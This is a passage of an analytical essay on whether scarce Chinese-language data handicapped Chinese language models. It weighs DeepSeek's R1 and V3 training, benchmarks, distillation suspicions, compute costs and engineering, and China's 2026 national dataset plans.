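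But pretraining data still mattered. Guo and colleagues say that V3 had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning, so it could produce plausible attempts for the later training to select from. In their early experiments with two smaller models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, the answers grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. A developer with a poor corpus could not have skipped straight to this stage, so R1-Zero's success is also evidence that V3's corpus was good enough.

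### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read, and the model was weak outside reasoning tasks. To make R1, the team had R1-Zero generate several solutions to each of thousands of problems and kept the correct, readable ones. They used V3 to clean up the writing, and human annotators helped rewrite and check the examples. This small set gave the model a starting style before the team ran another round of reinforcement learning.

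The resulting model then produced most of the next training set. It answered many prompts several times each, and the team kept about 600,000 correct answers. About 200,000 more samples, many of them reused from V3's post-training, covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks. The samples average about 5,400 tokens each, so the whole set comes to 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of V3's corpus. The team then trained V3's base model on these samples and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

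R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and 90.8 on MMLU, against 91.8. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it used OpenAI's reported scores, and the two companies' test conditions may differ. On SimpleQA, which tests factual questions in English, R1 scored 30.1 to o1's 47.0. Reinforcement learning had made R1 far better at mathematics but had not closed this gap.

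AIME 2024 took place before V3's data cutoff of July 2024, so memorization is a concern, as it was with Qwen. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions or solutions, but acknowledges that this filter can't catch paraphrases. AIME 2025 is a better test because its problems came out after R1 was trained. R1 solved 75% of them and o1 solved 80%. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in late January 2025, after an adjustment for writing style. Both results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the handicap claim.

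### Reasoning in two languages

R1-Zero often switched between Chinese and English within a single chain of reasoning. Guo and colleagues think this may be because V3's training data are mostly in those two languages. That seems likely, although the reinforcement learning questions were also in Chinese or English and may have encouraged the switching. The mixing suggests that V3 learned a good deal from both languages, but it isn't evidence of each language's share of the corpus. R1-Zero seems to have been bilingual, not anglicized in the way Cowen had thought possible.

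For R1, the team added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. To test its effect, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, already distilled from R1, with and without the reward. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on without the reward. When trained with it, the model kept to one language, did about as well in mathematics and got slightly worse at coding.

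R1-Zero also beat R1 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, by 88.1% to 78.8%. Their training differed in too many other ways to attribute the gap to R1-Zero's freedom to mix languages.

### Whether DeepSeek borrowed its data

One objection is that DeepSeek may have got its best data from American models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), media reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train R1, which would be distillation.

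DeepSeek's own experiments show why somemight be suspicious, because training on a stronger model's reasoning was a very effective shortcut, available to any developer who can obtain that reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B reached 72.6% on AIME 2024 after DeepSeek trained it on R1's 800,000 samples. The same base model reached only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

During the Nature review, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure, but thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 showed that DeepSeek's training method was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples.

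The researchers admitted that some of the web pages in V3's corpus contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. They said they had not intentionally included such answers in the last phase of pretraining. V3's data end in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, so by this account the crawled answers could not have included o1's reasoning.

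They also repeated the R1-Zero method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, also before o1. The trained model solved 18.1% of the AIME 2025 problems, against 4.6% for Alibaba's own assistant version. This is good evidence that the method works without o1's reasoning to copy. It doesn't show what DeepSeek did with R1, which an outsider would need the training data to check.

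Even if DeepSeek did train on OpenAI's outputs, the strong version of the handicap claim would still fail. Training on those outputs would only explain how DeepSeek got around a shortage of data, if it had one. The same applies to any later Chinese model trained on an American model's outputs.

Borrowing would support a different claim, that Chinese developers depend on American models and will struggle to overtake them. That claim could be true and would matter a lot for policy. But the suspicion about R1 concerned reasoning, not knowledge of Chinese facts, where V3 already had an advantage over GPT-4o. Any company that crawls the web, including American ones, can also pick up the same OpenAI-written answers.

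### The corpus for V4

DeepSeek has since more than doubled its corpus. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, the larger of two new models, and 32 trillion for the smaller V4-Flash. These totals are close to the 36 trillion Alibaba used for Qwen3. The model card (DeepSeek, 2026) gives a release date of 24 April 2026 and lists public and licensed data as the main sources for pretraining. NVIDIA's page for a later version, V4-Pro-0813, still lists more than 32 trillion tokens.

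The team built on V3's data, adding more multilingual text to capture less common knowledge from different cultures. It prioritized long documents such as scientific papers and filtered out mass-produced, auto-generated web pages, because training on too much such text can degrade a model.

V4 also suggests that DeepSeek's explanation for V3's weakness in English facts is incomplete. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the English test, the base model of V4-Flash scored 30.1 and that of V4-Pro 55.2, although the two were trained on almost the same number of tokens. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash has 284 billion. On C-Eval they were only a point apart, at 93.1 and 92.1. Recall of obscure facts seems to depend heavily on model size, so V3 may have trailed GPT-4o in English partly because of its size, not only because DeepSeek gave a larger share of its training tokens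 to Chinese.

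## How the explanation moved to compute and talent, and the data argument returned

After V3 and R1, it was hard to argue that a lack of text had kept Chinese developers from making strong models. Some analysts of Chinese AI now put more weight on computing power and engineering talent. In the summer of 2026, the data argument returned, backed by a government plan.

### Chips and data in the commentary

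The compute explanation predated 2025. Lu had stressed chips and talent in 2023, and *Five Real Problems of China's Large Language Model Industry* (Geopolitechs, 2024) discussed computing power, data and talent together nine months before V3 came out. The newsletter cited an estimate that OpenAI had used nearly 30,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. It also asked whether Chinese companies lacked chips or just didn't want to pay for them. They could still get chips through Nvidia's partners in China, though few startups could afford to buy and run them in large numbers.

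The same article gave a reason to distrust Chinese benchmark scores. Industry insiders said that some Chinese models were slightly changed foreign open models, and that the models highest on the leaderboards tended to be the most heavily repackaged. That was a fair worry in 2023, but it doesn't apply to V3, whose mixture-of-experts design is quite different from that of Llama 3, which uses every parameter for every token.

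One consultancy, Sinolytics, did shift its emphasis toward chips. In a short column for Table.Media's *AI* (2024) in September 2024, the month Alibaba released Qwen2.5, it called high-quality Chinese-language data "another critical resource" that Chinese companies were struggling to obtain, besides advanced chips. It said the shortage had started to strain the development of Chinese-language models. In a later white paper, based on research completed in March 2025, Sinolytics called chips China's "biggest vulnerability" in the race to artificial general intelligence. This is a modest revision at most, since the column had already mentioned chips and the white paper still counted data among the five main parts of the AI ecosystem.

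Others who stressed compute were new to the debate, so their arguments are evidence that a different explanation had become prominent, but not that anyone had changed their mind. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* calls compute the most fundamental input to AI, because it determines how well a country can develop algorithms and generate or process data. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, treats limited access to leading chips as a central constraint. It also raises the question of how American export controls interact with China's "increasingly durable adaptations".

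Asialink's point that compute can produce data fits what Alibaba did with synthetic text. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so Qwen2-72B would need about 1.4 × 10²³ operations to write a trillion tokens. That is about 2% of the compute used to train Qwen2.5-72B. Generation takes more chip time than this figure suggests, because chips work less efficiently when a model is writing and the developer throws away many samples. Even so, a developer with enough chips can generate a lot of text with fairly little compute.

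### The compute arithmetic

The usual estimate of training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

V3 processes each token with 37 billion of its parameters, called its active parameters. To predict a token, a model does about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
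|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 billion | about 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

The three corpora differ in size by little more than 20%, but Llama's training took about 5 times as many operations as Qwen's and 11 times as many as V3's. These American and Chinese developers differed far more in the compute they used than in the amount of text, which is a good reason to pay more attention to chips.

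A developer also needs compute to train on text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on the company's cluster. At that speed, V3's pretraining took about 54 days. A training run with as many operations as Llama's would have taken about 600 days on the same cluster, assuming the chips worked equally efficiently. Even with ten times as much text, DeepSeek would not have had enough chips to train on it in a reasonable time.

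However, the same numbers weaken a simple version of the compute explanation. V3 matched or beat Llama on most of DeepSeek's tests, and Qwen came close to Llama on Alibaba's. If a chip shortage held either company back, it didn't stop them from catching up with Llama. The comparison does favor the Chinese developers, because V3 came out months after Llama 3.1 and could draw on newer methods. Llama was also only the leading American open model, not the strongest American model overall. The same calculation isn't possible for GPT-4o because OpenAI had not disclosed its training compute.

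National figures are even harder to interpret. Asialink puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%. A fivefold gap must affect how many large experiments a country's companies can run and how many users they can serve. But it doesn't determine the size of any one training run, since a company can concentrate its chips on a single model. The 2023 argument rested on a similar mistake, which was to infer the size of a developer's corpus from China's share of the world's websites.

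### V3's chips and its $5.576 million

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek gave the following costs, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
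| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chip-hours are consistent with the estimate above. If pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, each chip performed about 340 trillion a second, which is well within what an H800 can do.

The total covers only V3's official training run. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change one part of a design or dataset to see what difference it makes. Because the figure is chip-hours times a rental price, it also leaves out salaries and whatever DeepSeek spent to collect, license and clean its text. V3 learned some of its reasoning in post-training from a model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours probably don't include the time used to train that model. So $5.576 million is a reasonable estimate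 of what it would cost to rent the chips and repeat the run with everything already worked out, but it is far less than DeepSeek had to spend to be able to make V3.

### Engineering talent

Since V3 needed so little compute, its developers' skill is an obvious explanation. The technical report gives some idea of what that skill involved.

The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. If all 671 billion parameters had been used for every token, training would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 18 times the actual number and more than Llama used. In this design, a part of the model called the router assigns each token to some of many small networks, called experts. A well-known problem is that the router can keep choosing the same few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle, and the unused experts learn little.

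Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a different method:

1. The router scores each expert on how well it suits the token.
2. The system adds a small adjustment, or bias, to each expert's score and picks the experts with the highest totals.
3. After each training step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.
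4. When the model combines the chosen experts' outputs, it weights them by the original scores, so the bias affects which experts do the work but not how much each one counts.

The team kept a very small penalty as well, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single passage.

Two other changes helped DeepSeek get more out of its chips. The team did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory and allow faster calculation than the 16-bit numbers developers commonly use. DeepSeek says it was the first to show that this works for such a large model. It also wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets chips exchange data while they calculate, which is especially useful on H800s because their connections are slower. DeepSeek says it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model during training, so it lost little time.

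This is good evidence that DeepSeek had very capable engineers, but much weaker evidence about talent in China generally, because one company's success doesn't show how many such people there are or whether rivals could hire them. Talent is also difficult to separate from compute. Skilled engineers can make do with fewer chips, but they need chips to test their ideas, and DeepSeek left those tests out of its published cost. Geopolitechs made a similar point about OpenAI, which had people from top research institutions and technology companies but still took more than eight years and a great deal of computing power to produce GPT-4.

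Talent is a better explanation than data for the results so far. The amount of text was similar in all three cases, while the methods differed a lot. But the results can have more than one cause. DeepSeek's emphasis on cleaning and choosing text suggests that V3's engineers would have achieved little with a bad corpus.

### The data argument after R1

Some writers never dropped the data argument. Li, Feng and Huang (2025) wrote in *Breaking through “data bottleneck” of AI large models* that China's corpora fell short in both quantity and quality, and proposed a national platform to manage them. In May 2025, four months after R1, an article carried by Hot Air noted that the share of websites in Chinese had fallen from 4.3% in 2013 to 1.3%. It also noted that China's Supreme People's Court had put 23 million rulings online in 2020 but only 3 million in 2023.

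The court rulings are a better example than the website share. They are long, carefully written documents about Chinese law, and English text or code can't replace them. Losing them could well make a model worse at Chinese legal questions but would hardly affect its mathematics, so the example supports only the narrow version of the handicap claim.

In August 2026 the argument returned in nearly its original form. The South China Morning Post reported that China was running out of Chinese-language training data, and The Next Web's *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (2026) made the same case. The Next Web again cited W3Techs' figure of 1.3% for Chinese, compared with nearly half for English, but described it as a share of web content instead of a share of websites, which is what W3Techs measures. It also noted that WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, don't share data with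 outside developers.

The share of websites in Chinese has not reliably indicated how much data developers can collect. It has fallen slightly since 2023, while Alibaba's training corpora grew twelvefold from Qwen1.5 to Qwen3. The Next Web also reports a 5% share for Japanese, almost four times that of Chinese, yet few people would conclude that Japanese developers have an advantage over Chinese ones.

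Sun Maosong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, and Kong Cunliang used a better measure in the newspaper Guangming Daily. They put the Chinese share of Common Crawl at about 4.8%, close to the 5.2% that Sinolytics cited in 2024, and said that existing corpora contained few reference works. According to The Next Web, Sun wants the authorities to digitize historical archives, ancient manuscripts, scientific literature and regional dialects. These proposals fit the narrow version because they would give models more knowledge of China and the Chinese language, whether or not the models were behind in other ways.

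The Next Web goes further, saying that the data shortage "explains part of the gap" between American and Chinese models. This is the strong version of the claim, but the article doesn't measure how much of the gap the shortage explains. It also says that data scarcity, unlike a shortage of chips, has no hardware workaround. That may be literally true, but developers have used other workarounds, such as English text, code, scanned documents and synthetic data. None of these helps much with a Sichuan dialect that few people write down, so the objection is stronger for the narrow version.

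It also claims that Chinese developers pay more per useful token than Western ones. Huanqiu's figures on labeling costs are only weak support for this, because labeling, in which people mark up or check examples, is a small part of preparing a pretraining corpus. Huanqiu reports that labeling Chinese data used to cost 1.8 to 2.5 times as much as labeling English data, because Chinese is more ambiguous and depends more on context, but that the work has become easier.

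The Next Web also contrasts China with Anthropic, which bought millions of printed books and destroyed them to scan them. The Chinese publisher Huaxia now forbids AI training on one of its new translations. If more publishers did this, good Chinese prose would be harder to get, but one warning in one book isn't much evidence of a wider refusal, and V3's corpus already included e-books.

### The plan for datasets by 2028

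The official plan is mostly about data for specific industries and technologies. On 8 June 2026, China's National Data Administration published a draft that aims to have validated datasets ready by 2028. *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) lists the fields the draft covers, which include manufacturing, agriculture, energy, transport, finance, healthcare, self-driving cars and robots. The plan calls for images, audio and video as well as text and code.

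According to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the target is a number of high-quality industrial datasets "validated through application" by the end of 2028. The plan describes a "data flywheel" in which practical uses determine what data to collect, the data improve models, and the models make the applications more useful. This process could help a factory or a hospital a great deal even if Chinese web text were plentiful, because a general model trained on the whole web learns little about the vibrations of a particular turbine, in China or elsewhere.

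The reported size of these datasets also shows that they have little to do with web text. According to *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026), a Xinhua report, the collection held more than 1,565 petabytes at the end of June, up over 60% in three months. At about four bytes per token, Qwen3's 36-trillion-token corpus would take up only about 0.14 petabytes. The national collection is more than 10,000 times as large, so most of it is presumably images, video, measurements and other records. Its growth therefore doesn't show whether good Chinese prose is becoming less scarce.

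The public text corpora are tiny by comparison. In September 2026 the Cyber Security Association of China released version 4.0 of its basic corpus of Chinese internet text, which holds 120 gigabytes according to IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布* (2026). If the corpus is mostly Chinese characters, that is about 22 to 27 billion tokens, or less than 0.1% of Qwen3's corpus. It is a fifth the size of the cleaned text that researchers in Beijing extracted from Common Crawl for ChineseWebText. A small, carefully checked corpus can still be useful for particular subjects, but it won't make up a shortage of trillions of tokens.

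Science is a better candidate. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026) launched a collection called AoCang in July, built from scientific data, papers, patents and books. In Guangming Daily's *大模型要“读懂”科学需要怎样的科技语料？* (2026), Sun Ninghui of the Chinese Academy of Engineering explains that collecting scientific data isn't enough, because they come with physical constraints and information about measurement error. According to the article, valuable sources are also scattered, and arrangements for licensing them need work. These claims seem reasonable, but they are about specialist knowledge, not the Chinese language, and American developers also need well-documented scientific data.

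Some Chinese writers are mainly concerned about values. In *人工智能与语料库协同构建中国自主知识体系*, Xiong and Liu (2026) argue that models trained mainly on English absorb Western concepts and priorities. They want more Chinese text so that China can build its own "knowledge system". A model could have this fault and still get top scores in mathematics. A manager at the Chinese speech-technology company iFlytek, quoted by Huanqiu, gives a more practical example, saying that models need Chinese context to reason correctly about ideas in traditional medicine such as "dampness".

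A controlled comparison of models trained on different amounts of good Chinese text could measure these effects. The Next Web cites no such experiment, and neither the iFlytek example nor Xiong and Liu's argument is a substitute for one.

Some analysts even see data as a Chinese strength. Three weeks before The Next Web called it a bottleneck, *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race* (Chen, 2026) reported that analysts considered language data a "more winnable" area for China than chips, though they also saw continuing problems with scarcity and quality. Data can be both a bottleneck and more winnable than chips, since the government can do more about undigitized archives than about American export controls. But "winnable" is a judgment about where effort might succeed, and it doesn't show that a shortage of text has made Chinese models worse.
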